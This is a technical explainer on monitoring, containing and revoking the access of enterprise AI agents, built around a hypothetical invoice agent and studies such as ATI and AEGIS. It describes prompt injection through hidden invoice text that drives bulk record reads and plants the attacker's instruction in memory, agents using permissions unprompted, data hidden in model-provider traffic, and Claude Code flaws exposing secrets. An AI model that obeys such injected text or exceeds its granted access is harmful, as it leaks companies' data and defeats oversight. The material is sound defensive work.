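A company has to check permissions separately, because the agent may hold many it rarely uses. Suppose the invoice agent receives standing permission to read contracts for an audit, and later to create suppliers during a merger. Both approvals make sense at the time, but nobody removes the permissions when the work ends. AWS warns of a similar problem with access to agents' memory, where companies set policies at deployment and never revisit them.

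Extra permissions can be dangerous in combination, as in Campbell's composition drift, and agents may use them without being asked, as Cao and colleagues found. A behavioural baseline might react only once the agent starts using them, and a moving baseline would soon treat regular use as normal. *From Admission to Invariants* describes a related problem in which a detector that counted tool calls could not detect that agents were delegating work through longer and longer chains. The paper's own measure, which included chain length, detected this drift at step 130, sooner than it detected any other kind tested.

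The company could review the agent's standing permissions every three months, using a list that shows who approved each one, why, and when the agent last used it. By default, staff would remove any permission unused for 90 days. If the agent needs it again, it can make an incremental privilege request. Giving every permission an expiry date is safer still, because access then ends even if nobody holds the review.

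Reviewers should compare the full list of the agent's current permissions with those the company originally approved for the job. If they look only at what has changed since the last review, they can accept one reasonable addition each quarter and never notice how much access the agent has gained in total.

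## Revoking access when behaviour deviates

An alert from the behavioural baseline has no effect until the systems that the agent uses start refusing its requests. Suppose hidden text in an invoice makes the invoice agent read supplier records, one every two seconds. A detector that examines the log every five minutes raises an alert. The company's systems then have to do the following:

1. The detector sends the policy engine the agent's identity, the current run and the unusual actions.
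2. The policy engine chooses a response from the company's written policy or passes the alert to a person.
3. The credential issuer stops giving the agent tokens, even if the agent presents a valid workload identity.
4. The issuer notifies every system that accepts its tokens, such as the accounts system.
5. The enforcement points in front of those systems reject the tokens that the agent already holds.
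6. The host stops the agent, and the accounts system cancels any jobs that the agent has started there.

If the company only stops issuing tokens, the agent can keep using its current one for up to 15 minutes.

### Stopping the agent and revoking its authority

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, describes stopping execution and revoking authority as separate operations. If the company stops the invoice agent's container but doesn't revoke its token, a thief who has copied the token can keep using it from another machine. AWS warns that the stopped agent can also restart with the same identity and permissions. Orchestration software may restart it automatically, because a stopped container looks like a crash.

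If the company revokes the token but leaves the agent running, the agent's next call to the accounts system fails. However, the agent may already have started an export of every supplier record, and the system can finish it without checking the token again. The agent can also send whatever it has read to any outside address that the network allows.

OpenAI recommends that a suspension block new credentials, end the affected tasks and sessions, and pass the revocation on to other systems. Responders should then verify that earlier tokens no longer work and that delegated work has stopped.

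### How the accounts system checks a token

The accounts system can verify the invoice agent's signed token without contacting the issuer, which is fast and works even when the issuer is down. But revocation doesn't alter the token, so the accounts system will accept a revoked one until it expires.

The accounts system can instead query the issuer about each token. *OAuth Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) defines this query. The issuer returns whether the token is still active and which permissions it carries, so the accounts system can reject a revoked token at the next call. This adds traffic and makes the accounts system more dependent on the issuer. If 200 agents each make a call every two seconds, the issuer has to answer 100 queries a second, and if it fails, the accounts system can't check any tokens.

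Storing each answer for a minute would reduce the traffic, but the accounts system might accept a revoked token for another minute. The guide *Token Introspection Endpoint* describes this as a trade-off between performance and security. A company could reasonably use stored answers for reading purchase orders and make a new query for every change to a supplier's record.

### Sending warnings between systems

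In a third option, the accounts system verifies tokens by itself, and the issuer notifies it of revoked ones. The accounts system keeps a list of revoked tokens, which stays short because it can delete each entry once the token expires.

*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines a standard way to send such warnings. A transmitter sends security events to a receiver over a stream that the two have set up. It can push each event as it occurs, or the receiver can poll for new ones. For the invoice agent, the issuer would be the transmitter and the enforcement point the receiver. The endpoint protection service could also be a transmitter, with the issuer as its receiver.

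The framework covers delivery. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP), define eight types of event to send over it:

| Event | What it reports | Possible use for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Session revoked | The end of a session | Reject the agent's current tokens |
| Token claims change | A new value for something in a token | Remove one permission |
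| Credential change | A new, changed, revoked or deleted credential | Stop accepting the agent's certificate |
| Assurance level change | A stronger or weaker login method | Little, since the agent doesn't log in like a person |
| Device compliance change | A device's move into or out of compliance | React when the host's sensor stops |
| Session established | A new session | Find a run that nobody scheduled |
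| Session presented | A session that is in use | List the agent's active sessions |
| Risk level change | A new rating of low, medium or high | Require approval for more actions |

Each event identifies its subject, which can be a human or "robotic" user, a device or a session. It can also include the time of the change, who or what initiated it, and a reason.

The framework from Tulshibagwale and colleagues lets each deployment decide whether an event is only information or a command that the receiver must enforce, so the framework itself doesn't oblige the receiver to cut off access. The company therefore has to agree with the operator of each system on whether the system must act on an event, and how quickly.

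The IETF draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (AI-Auth; Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. Any participant may subscribe to these events, including the agent, its tools and the systems it uses. A recipient should reduce access, for instance by ending sessions or checking the policy again, and must not use a revoked token once notified. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own, so the requirements may change.

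A warning can also get lost. The transmitter should hold events while a stream is paused, but it may drop some, and it holds none if the stream is disabled. To check that a stream still works, the receiver can request a test message, called a verification event, at any time. The company could have the enforcement point request one every minute and alert staff if none arrives.

The OpenID Foundation made both specifications final and lists Apple, IBM and Okta among their adopters, but two products that support them may still not work together. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) proposes a minimum set of features, but a product has to support only one of three uses: revoked sessions, changed credentials or device compliance. A transmitter that reports only device compliance and a receiver that handles only revoked sessions would both conform but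 could exchange nothing useful. The draft also makes polling the default, so a company that wants pushed events has to request them.

### How much an agent can do before it loses access

The worst-case exposure is

exposure = detection delay + time until resources reject the token.

Suppose detection takes 5 minutes, the token has 15 minutes left and the accounts system verifies it alone. The agent can act for 20 minutes, which at one action every two seconds means 600 actions. If a pushed event takes effect in 10 seconds, the agent has 310 seconds and can take 155 actions. Other arrangements fall in between or do slightly better:

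| How the accounts system checks tokens | Longest time until it rejects the token | Actions possible |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, 15 minutes left | 15 minutes | 600 |
| Alone, 5 minutes left | 5 minutes | 300 |
| With the issuer, answers stored for 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 180 |
| Alone, with pushed events | 10 seconds | 155 |
| With the issuer at every call | Almost none | About 150 |

With pushed events, the agent takes 150 of the 155 actions before anyone detects the problem. Faster delivery could prevent at most five more actions, while halving the detection delay would prevent 75.

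These figures assume that the policy engine responds immediately. If a person takes 30 minutes to decide, the agent can take 1,055 actions even with pushed events. Without pushed events, the issuer might renew the token just before the person decides, and the agent could then take 1,500. The issuer can prevent some of these actions by suspending renewals as soon as the alert arrives. If the alert is false, the agent loses access for at most the time between the token's expiry and the decision.

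Fast revocation can't prevent a single harmful action, such as a fraudulent change of bank details, so those changes still need prior approval. For reads, the company can cap the rate at the enforcement point. A cap of 100 records an hour would limit the agent to about 100 records during the 20 minutes, however slow the detector was.

### Tokens passed to other agents

Suppose the invoice agent asks a second agent to check suppliers' addresses, and the second agent asks a third to search a company register. Each agent receives its own token through token exchange. The accounts system may reject the invoice agent's token and still accept the other two, because they have different identifiers and expiry times.

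The delay between revoking access and ending it can grow each time one agent passes access to another. If a second agent gets a 15-minute token just before the company revokes the first agent's token, and exchanges it just before it expires for another 15-minute token for a third agent, the third agent can continue for almost 30 minutes after the revocation. To prevent this, the issuer can record which token led to which, refuse to exchange any token derived from a revoked one, and make each new token expire no later than the one it came from.

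The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that a revocation at any point in a delegation chain invalidate everything downstream, either through a central service or through events. It also recommends that delegated tokens last only seconds to minutes and that companies limit the length of the chains they control. Short lifetimes matter most when an agent in the chain belongs to another company, which may not subscribe to the issuer's events.

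A tool that forwards the agent's own token causes a different problem, because the issuer has no record of who else holds it. The IETF's *AI-Auth* draft recommends exchanging the token for a new one instead. Inside a service with several components, the draft suggests transaction tokens, which work for only one transaction with fixed details. A component given one to check supplier 4471's address couldn't use it to look up another supplier.

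The company also has to stop the other agents' work. The second agent may already have copied the addresses into a file, and cancelling its token won't delete them.

### Choosing a response

Most alerts will be false, so a company that revokes everything after each one would do itself considerable damage. It can choose a response according to its confidence in the alert and the harm that the agent could do:

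| Response | Example for the invoice agent | When it fits | Cost if the alert is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the scope | Allow reads only for suppliers in the current batch | Low confidence, limited harm | A few invoices wait |
| Require approval | A person confirms each match before it enters the queue | Low confidence, serious harm | Staff time |
| Isolate | Block the container's network traffic but keep it for investigators | High confidence, or harm that grows by the minute | Invoice matching stops |
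| Revoke everything | Reject all of the agent's tokens, identities and delegated access | Strong evidence that an attacker has control | Invoice matching and dependent work stop until staff restore them |

A rough calculation can help with the choice. If p is the probability that the alert is right, H the harm that a response would prevent and C the cost of a mistaken response, the response is worth making when

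pH > (1 − p)C.

Suppose one alert in 100 indicates a real attack. If narrowing a credential's scope by mistake costs $10 in staff time, narrowing it is worthwhile when it would prevent more than $990 of harm in a real attack. If a mistaken revocation costs $1,000, revocation has to prevent more than $99,000 of harm. A second, independent signal might raise the probability of an attack to one half, and revocation would then be worthwhile if it prevented more than $1,000 of harm. Companies rarely know these amounts precisely, but the calculation shows why they can automate the mildest responses to weak alerts.

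The event standards are better suited to drastic responses than to graded ones. An issuer that wants to narrow the scope of an existing token or ask for more approvals would probably send an event reporting a change in token claims or risk level. Neither event is among the three uses in the draft interoperability profile. A company that wants graded responses should therefore test them with each product, or have the issuer end the current session and provide a new token with fewer permissions.

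AWS recommends automatically isolating an agent within minutes once an anomaly exceeds a set severity, because the agent could continue for hours before someone quarantines it manually. OpenAI would limit automation to well-bounded actions the company has approved beforehand, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people. A company can follow both by letting software suspend one agent and requiring a person to decide on anything wider. OpenAI also advises responders to remove the narrowest affected authority. If the problem is one run of the invoice agent at one branch, the company doesn't have to stop every copy.

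### Keeping the evidence

AWS describes three steps for isolating an agent automatically. The system first saves a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations. It then attaches a policy that denies all actions to the agent's role, the set of permissions under which the agent uses AWS services. Finally, it notifies dependent workflows that the agent is in quarantine. The role remains so that investigators can see what it allowed.

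Saving the snapshot before revoking access protects evidence that could disappear when the sessions end, but it also gives the agent more time to act. If the snapshot takes a minute, the invoice agent can read another 30 records. Pausing the container would stop the agent and preserve its memory, and the company could then take the snapshot and revoke access. The pause doesn't stop a thief with a copied token, so if theft is possible, the issuer should send the revocation at the same time as the pause.

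The policy on the AWS role blocks only calls to AWS services. The accounts system accepts tokens from the credential issuer, so it needs a separate warning to complete the revocation.

Investigators have to distinguish what the agent attempted from what it achieved. OpenAI recommends records that link each attempt to the policy decision and the effect on other systems. A blocked request to change bank details may mean that someone is attacking the agent. If the change went through, the company also has to restore the correct details and stop any payment to the new account.

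### When the revocation is a mistake

An agent that suddenly loses access may leave work half finished. For example, if an invoice covers three purchase orders, the agent might write only two matches to the queue before its token stops working. Staff could then pay too little, or the agent could repeat all three matches after a restart and cause a double payment. The accounts system can prevent both errors by accepting the three matches together or not at all, and by giving each invoice a unique number so that a repeated entry replaces the earlier one.

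The Coalition for Secure AI allows a grace period for operations already in progress, but prefers rapid revocation when the risk is high. A general grace period of 30 seconds would let a hijacked agent take another 15 actions. It would be safer to let the agent finish only the transaction it had already begun.

Revoking an agent's access can do more harm through lost service than through the transactions it leaves unfinished. When an invoice agent is handling 80 invoices an hour at year end, a mistaken four-hour revocation leaves 320 waiting. AWS recommends giving dependent workflows circuit breakers, rules that switch to a fallback when an agent is unavailable. A payment workflow, for example, could send urgent invoices to staff instead of failing.

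An attacker might also trigger a false alarm on purpose, for example by emailing an invoice that lists hundreds of supplier names and causes the agent to look them all up. If the company revokes the agent's access automatically, one such email is enough to stop invoice matching. The attacker could send another each time staff restored access, perhaps until staff turned off the detector or started approving invoices in a hurry.

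If an attacker sends an email to trigger a revocation, the company can limit the disruption by setting that email aside and letting the agent process the other invoices under a narrower token. The company can also limit how many agents' access software may revoke in an hour without a person's approval. This limit shouldn't apply to suspending permission for dangerous actions, such as changes to bank details. Otherwise, an attacker could use it up with decoy alerts and then attack another agent.

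### Restoring access

People need a way to overrule the automatic system, whether to quarantine an agent or to restore one. AWS recommends a manual procedure for both, with a record of each use and approval from more than one person before an agent returns to work. The second approval is useful because staff whose invoices are piling up while an agent is quarantined have a strong incentive to believe the alarm was false.

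OpenAI advises companies to write down in advance who responds, how to stop an agent and what they require before it can resume. For the invoice agent, the requirements could be:

1. Staff have identified the cause and set aside the email or other input responsible.
2. They have corrected any false matches or supplier records.
3. They have removed suspicious notes from the agent's memory.
4. The host and image have passed new posture checks.
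5. The agent has processed a set of old invoices correctly in a test environment.

The issuer can then give the agent new credentials instead of reactivating the old ones, which a thief may have copied. None of the eight CAEP events restores a revoked session, so the agent has to start a new one. A delayed revocation event could end this new session by mistake if it names only the agent. The accounts system should therefore compare the revocation time, if the transmitter included it, with the session's start time.

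At first, the new token might only let the agent read invoices and purchase orders, while staff enter the matches. If the agent works normally for a day, the company can restore its permission to write to the queue.

The company should practise the whole procedure before it needs it. AWS suggests a test every quarter, and OpenAI suggests drills that include a compromised tool and an attempt to send out sensitive data. During a test, staff could also measure the exposure directly by triggering an alert on a test copy of the invoice agent and recording when each system starts rejecting its calls.

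## How the controls work together on one task

The controls depend on evidence from one another, and one working day of the invoice agent shows how that evidence passes between them. As in the earlier examples, the agent reads about 40 supplier records an hour (standard deviation 5), its tokens last 15 minutes, and the detector examines the log every five minutes. The enforcement point allows at most 100 record reads in any 60 minutes.

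### One day with the invoice agent

The evening before, the company released a new image with a corrected PDF library and a longer set of standing instructions. The host starts the image at 8:00. The SPIRE agent finds the image's digest in the registration entry and provides the identity document. The credential issuer finds the digest on the allowlist, confirms that the host's sensor reported two minutes ago with no open alerts, and signs a token for the four everyday permissions.

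The issuer also sends the new digest to the detector, which learned its baseline from the old image. The detector marks that baseline as outdated and switches to a provisional one, which staff built by running the new version on 500 past invoices. For the next two weeks, the policy engine gives the detector's alerts less weight than usual.

By 10:30 the agent has matched 100 invoices and used ten tokens. Staff then open a ticket because supplier 4471 has changed banks. The agent asks for permission to update that one record, and an employee confirms the new account by calling the number on file. The issuer then signs a token that contains the account number and is valid for ten minutes, and sends a copy of the approval to the detector. Supplier updates are rare enough to trigger an alert, but this one matches the approval, so the detector only logs it. It would still flag an update to any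 other supplier.

At 13:05 the agent opens an invoice containing a hidden instruction to export every supplier's record, and it starts reading one record every two seconds. It has already read 40 in the past hour, so it reaches its hourly limit after about 60 more, at 13:07, and the enforcement point starts rejecting its reads. At 13:10 the detector counts 100 reads in the past hour, which is 12 standard deviations above the mean, and about 60 of them were for one invoice.

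The new instructions might have caused the extra reads, and the image and host both pass their checks, so the policy engine starts with a mild response. It raises the agent's risk level from low to medium and sends the enforcement point an event that revokes the current token. The next token lasts five minutes instead of 15 and covers only the suppliers in the current batch. The issuer refuses any request to change a record. The agent carries on with other invoices while the suspicious email waits for a person to review it.

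An employee starts investigating at 13:20. Every log entry for the task shares a correlation ID, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends, so she can see the email, the reads and the access decisions together. At 13:50 she finds the hidden text, pauses the container and revokes all the agent's credentials. The network log shows connections only to the accounts system and the model provider. However, the agent has saved a note that repeats the attacker's instruction, and she deletes it.

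The agent restarts from the approved image, passes the posture checks and processes a set of old invoices correctly. At 15:00 the issuer gives it a new five-minute, read-only token, and staff enter the matches until the next afternoon. The 70-minute stop has delayed about 47 invoices. Staff also remove the attack from the data for the new baseline.

| Time | Evidence | From | To | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
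| 8:00 | New image digest | Issuer | Detector | Old baseline marked out of date |
| 8:00 | Recent report, no alerts | Host sensor | Issuer | Token for 15 minutes |
| 10:40 | Approval for one update | Issuer | Detector | No alert for that update |
| 13:10 | Score of 12 | Detector | Policy engine | Higher risk level, shorter and narrower token |
| 13:10 | Revocation event | Policy engine | Enforcement point | Old token rejected |
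| 15:00 | Cause found, tests passed | Staff | Issuer | New read-only token |

The Coalition for Secure AI's sample rule for payments limits the amount and the supplier, and requires the agent's risk score to be below 70. The example doesn't include a method for calculating the score. If most of the score came from a learned baseline, the payment rule would be prone to the same false alarms and would also tend to miss slow drift in the agent's behaviour.

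The coalition also suggests marking an agent as "tainted" once it has handled sensitive data and barring it from outside services until someone clears the mark. The invoice agent handles supplier records all day, so it would always be tainted. It would need an exception to reach its model provider, and data could leave through that exception.

### What each control catches

The table shows what each control does by itself:

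| Failure | Image check | Host check | Privilege request | Behavioural baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Prevents, if the policy names the digest | Misses, unless the sensor recognises malicious code | Prevents unapproved record changes | Detects large changes in behaviour |
| Disabled sensor | Misses | Detects, and prevents the next token | Misses | Misses |
| Stolen token | Misses, but prevents renewal by the thief | Misses | Prevents unapproved record changes | Detects unusual use |
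| Manipulated input | Misses | Misses, unless a new program starts | Prevents a fraudulent bank change, if the approver checks the facts | Detects bulk reads, misses a false match |
| Mistaken agent | Misses | Misses | Prevents actions outside the token's scope | Detects unusual mistakes only |
| Slow drift | Misses | Misses | Misses drift within everyday permissions | Moving baseline misses, fixed reference detects |

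Revocation has no column because it acts only after another control has raised an alert.

An agent usually passes both posture checks even when its input has been manipulated, it has made a mistake or its behaviour is slowly drifting. A company that spends most of its budget on attestation is therefore still exposed to the problems that distinguish agents from conventional programs. None of the four controls reliably catches an isolated false match, so the company still depends on the accounts system and the employee who approves the payment to catch it.

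### Where controls fail together

If two controls each miss one attack in 10 and their misses are independent, one attack in 100 gets past both. If half of each control's misses come from a cause that defeats both, about one in 20 does. The number of controls therefore matters less than whether the same event can defeat several of them.

The host is the most important shared weakness. An attacker who controls its kernel could falsify both the SPIRE agent's report on the image and the sensor's report on its own health. The detector would still have accurate data if its log came from a gateway on another machine, which is a good reason to put the gateway there.

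One control can also weaken another. Companies often run agents in virtual machines or similar sandboxes to contain them, but according to Forkast, the same boundary stops the host's endpoint protection from monitoring activity inside it. The host's sensor could report a healthy status while recording almost nothing the agent does. The issuer would need a sensor inside the sandbox, or a rule that doesn't count the host's sensor as evidence about the agent.

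Approvers and automatic classifiers can fail together if both judge an action by what the user appears to want. InfoQ (2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible-looking but harmful instruction. Since the instruction came from the authorised user, a person or classifier judging by the user's intent would have had little reason to refuse it. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code blocks network access by default and limits writing to the project's folder, regardless of what the user intends. The company says the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

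Controls can also run in the wrong order. InfoQ describes a flaw in which Claude Code processed a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Those settings could run a command at startup. Anthropic fixed the flaw by delaying the processing until after the user's decision. The invoice agent would have a similar flaw if it loaded tools from a remote server before the issuer had checked them.

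An administrator account can be another shared weakness. If it can edit the allowlist, exempt a host from the sensor rule and reset the baseline, anyone who steals it can switch off all three controls in a few minutes. The company should divide those powers among several people and keep the record of changes where none of them can alter it.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Few researchers have measured several of these controls together. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, added them one at a time to a simulated federation of eight organisations, each with five agents that handle student records. ATI has five parts:

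- Identity requires every request to have a signature from the sending agent's private key.
- Trust checks the agent's certificate, which must come from its own organisation's certificate authority.
- Attestation compares the running model, one tool and the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) with approved versions.
- Policy checks every database read and write against three fixed rules.
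- Accountability records allowed actions in a signed log but blocks nothing.

The security tests used two of the organisations. The researchers tried each of 14 attacks with five wordings on five models, three times each, and five judge models voted on whether the defence had stopped the attack. These are some of the results:

| Attack | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with all four blocking parts | Part responsible |
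|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | 20% | 100% | Identity |
| Unverifiable certificate | 53% | 100% | Trust |
| Substituted model | 0% | 100% | Attestation |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% | Attestation |
| Repeated transaction | 15% | 75% | Policy |
| Unauthorised change to another organisation's records | 15% | 71% | Policy |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% | None |
| Collusion between offices | 31% | 32% | None (logged for review) |
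| Average of all 14 | 43% | 84% | |

The average depends on the mix of attacks. If half of all attacks were prompt injections and the rest were spread evenly over the other 13 kinds, the same defences would stop about 69%. Attackers who know about the certificate checks have good reason to send a poisoned document instead. For prompt injection, the choice of model mattered far more than ATI did, since two of the five models never resisted it and another resisted it 93% of the time.

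The policy rules stopped only about three quarters of the attacks they targeted because each rule depends on the agent making a particular kind of call. The rule against repeated transactions, for example, relies on a transaction ID, which some models left out. A company that writes a similar rule for the invoice agent should make the accounts system reject any match without an invoice number.

The checks took about 174 microseconds per request on a laptop. If the invoice agent made 2,000 calls a day, the checks would add about a third of a second in total. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with ATI as without it (92% and 91%), although there were only 90 trials of each.

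A simulation like this can show that the checks fit together and make the right decision when their inputs are accurate, but it is much weaker evidence about an attacker who falsifies the inputs. All eight organisations and the monitor that checked the agents ran in one process. When the researchers substituted a model, nothing on the simulated host tried to report the approved model's name. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI can't detect false reports from a compromised host. Their perfect scores therefore confirm the unsurprising point that a comparison of two values works.

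The evidence also has smaller problems. The agents ran on older or small models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the early trials may have counted empty replies from a model. For three attacks, the researchers ran only the baseline and the deciding step and inferred the rest. Excluding those three doesn't change the overall pattern, since the average still rises from 40% to 80%.

Nguyen and Husain also released a software package for checking agents from other companies, though the experiments didn't use it. The sender's certificate authority writes the approved model, tools and prompt into the agent's identity token. Each request also contains a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiver compares the report with the token. A supplier's agent could use this to ask the invoice system about a payment date, but the receiver would still have to trust the supplier's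 host.

### AEGIS on a high-performance computer

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested part of their design on real hardware. Their system, AEGIS (not the TraceAegis detector described earlier), protects high-performance computing clusters, which many scientists share for simulations and data analysis. The paper addresses attackers who use a file or tool to hijack an agent that has a valid login. The network has to allow the agent's encrypted requests to the language model, so the hijacked agent can hide stolen data in them. The invoice agent could leak data the same way, through its connection to its model provider.

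AEGIS works as follows:

1. Before a job starts, the operator declares which files, network addresses and tools the agent may use and how much data it may send. AEGIS signs this profile and ties it to the job.
2. A probe in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens files, starts programs or makes connections.
3. Every second, the host sends a signed summary to a central verifier.
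4. The verifier compares the summary with the profile and with other agents' activity. If one agent writes a file and another soon reads it, the verifier can raise an alert.
5. Depending on the severity, the cluster's scheduler slows the job, removes its file access, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

On one server, AEGIS detected all four attacks in each of three trials: a poisoned file in shared storage, poisoned text from another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents that passed data between them. The median detection delay was half a second, because the researchers started each attack midway through a one-second reporting interval. By then the agents had sent between 50 and 519 bytes, which is very little scientific data but enough to include a bank account number.

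The verifier used less than 0.06% of the server's processing time. The probe added more overhead, slowing a program that only read files by 28%, which is a worst case. The estimated overhead for 500 agents is about 4%, but that figure comes from a controlled test program, not a working cluster.

They used the same program to compare AEGIS with simpler defences. A network filter for sensitive data, a file audit and a strict sandbox each detected two of the four attacks. A monitor that analysed each agent's behaviour separately detected none. When they removed any one of four specialised checks from AEGIS, it missed only one attack. Without the comparison between agents, for example, it missed the pair of agents that passed data to each other. With only a list of permitted file paths, it missed all four attacks.

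This is useful evidence that the checks cover different attacks, but weaker evidence about attacks the researchers didn't think of, because they designed both the attacks and the checks. AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 legitimate actions, which is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 7%. The results cover only detection, so they don't show how quickly the scheduler would stop an agent or how much data that would protect.

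AEGIS relies on declared limits instead of a learned baseline. That suits a cluster, where each job has a stated purpose and the operator controls its start and end. Li and colleagues admit that the protection depends on how good the profile is. They also assume that the kernel and the scheduler are trustworthy, so AEGIS has the same weakness as ATI on a compromised host.

### Credentials that the issuer never sees

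Checks at issuance don't stop an agent from using a credential it already has. Suppose a developer gave the invoice agent an API key for the accounts system to speed up a test, and the key is still in the container's environment variables, the settings that a program receives when it starts. The agent could use the key to change a supplier's record without requesting a credential from the issuer. The image and host would pass every check, and revoking the agent's tokens wouldn't disable the key.

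Microsoft (2026) showed how an agent can reach such a secret. It examined a version of Claude Code that works automatically on software projects and reads text that strangers can submit. The agent's file-reading tool could open a system file listing the environment variables, including the language model's API key and possibly other credentials. Neither the issuer nor a permission prompt would necessarily have stopped the agent, because it was only reading a file. Anthropic has since blocked access to such files.

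Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* argues the problem will grow. Developers are creating very large numbers of API keys and service account passwords for agents. Okta, which sells identity software, expects attackers to find and abuse these credentials. It also expects each theft to do more damage because companies give agents broad access.

Again, the most reliable remedy is for the accounts system to accept only tokens from the issuer. Before that change, the company can search its images, configuration files and environment variables for keys and cancel any it finds. The detector's log should cover every call to the accounts system, including calls made with an API key, or this activity won't appear in the baseline.

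The invoice agent may still need one long-lived secret, the key for its model provider. The company can keep this key in a gateway outside the container, and the gateway can add it to each call. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* recommends this kind of setup, in which agents never hold credentials. A hijacked agent could still misuse the gateway while running, but it couldn't give the key to anyone else.

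### Matching the controls to the risk

The full set of controls would be excessive for an agent that answers questions about the canteen menu. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore sorts uses of agents by what the agent can do and how much harm it could cause:

| Capability | Risk | Example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Answering public questions | Narrow, short-lived accounts and basic logs |
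| High | Low | Automating internal work with little impact | Short-lived tokens and anomaly detection |
| Low | High | Reading sensitive data | Attestation and temporary credentials for each task |
| High | High | Financial operations | All of these, with continuous checks and human approval |

The coalition places an invoice-processing agent at level 3 on its 0-to-5 autonomy scale and treats level 3 and above as high capability. The agent also works with money, so it belongs in the last row of the matrix. The two middle rows show the reasoning behind the matrix. An agent that can take many different actions needs its behaviour watched, while one that can do little but reads sensitive data mainly needs strict control over who gets the credential.

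Anthropic's guide, also from 2026, grades controls in three tiers by an organisation's maturity and risk tolerance. Sources name the tiers differently. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), the post that announced the guide, calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) and the Identity Defined Security Alliance call them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. Pomerium, which sells access software, also quotes a sentence from the guide that uses "Enterprise", so the guide itself probably uses the second set of names. This could cause confusion because "Advanced" is the middle tier in one version and the highest in the other.

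Pomerium summarises the controls as follows:

| Area | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identity, short-lived tokens | Managed certificates that both sides check | Hardware-backed identity and attestation |
| Access | Fixed roles, with everything else denied | Rules that use context, temporary extra privileges | Checks at every action, just-in-time access |
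| Monitoring | Fixed thresholds | Learned baselines and automatic containment | Machine learning analysis and automated procedures |

The two schemes can lead to different controls for the same agent. According to Pomerium, most organisations should aim for the Enterprise tier, where the invoice agent would have a learned baseline but no attestation. The coalition recommends attestation even for an agent that only reads sensitive data. Its matrix is the better starting point for a company with several agents, because some may be harmless and others dangerous. Anthropic's tiers are more useful for planning what to build next, since each tier adds to the one before.

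Controls that only slow an attacker down are useful when someone will use the delay to respond. The guide also rejects these controls, because AI tools make it easy for attackers to persist. By that test, the cap of 100 supplier records an hour is inadequate, since a hijacked agent could keep reading until it had them all. But in the example above, the cap limited the loss to about 60 records while the detector caught up.

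Pomerium highlights two measurements that the guide recommends before any other spending on detection: how long an anomaly lasts before a person notices it, and what share of alerts staff investigate. In the example, the employee started work 15 minutes after the attack began. The guide also advises companies to "automate the bookkeeping around incidents, not the decisions", which is hard to reconcile with the automatic containment in its own Enterprise tier. The invoice agent's company compromised by letting software reduce the token's permissions and leaving a person to decide whether to stop the agent entirely.

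### Little measurement behind the guidance

The essay *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* criticizes Anthropic's guide for naming no authors and citing no sources. It calls the tiered controls competent but finds mistakes in the guide's history and account of government rules, such as a claim that all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027. The essay argues that when a paper cites no sources, readers can judge the parts they can't check only by the errors they can catch.

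Citations would show where the recommendations came from, but not how well they work. Pomerium's summary gives no figures for how many more attacks the Enterprise tier stops than the Foundation tier, and the Coalition for Secure AI gives none for its matrix. A company therefore can't tell from either scheme whether attestation for the invoice agent would be worth more than hiring another employee to investigate alerts.

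Products have a similar gap. Nguyen and Husain looked at four open-source tools or proposals for governing agents, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Microsoft publishes detection rates for the toolkit's prompt injection detector but says it has not yet published a benchmark of how often attacks get past the toolkit's policy enforcement. Nguyen and Husain found no such benchmark for the other three. Anthropic has called for shared data and better ways to measure agent security, in written answers to questions on the subject.
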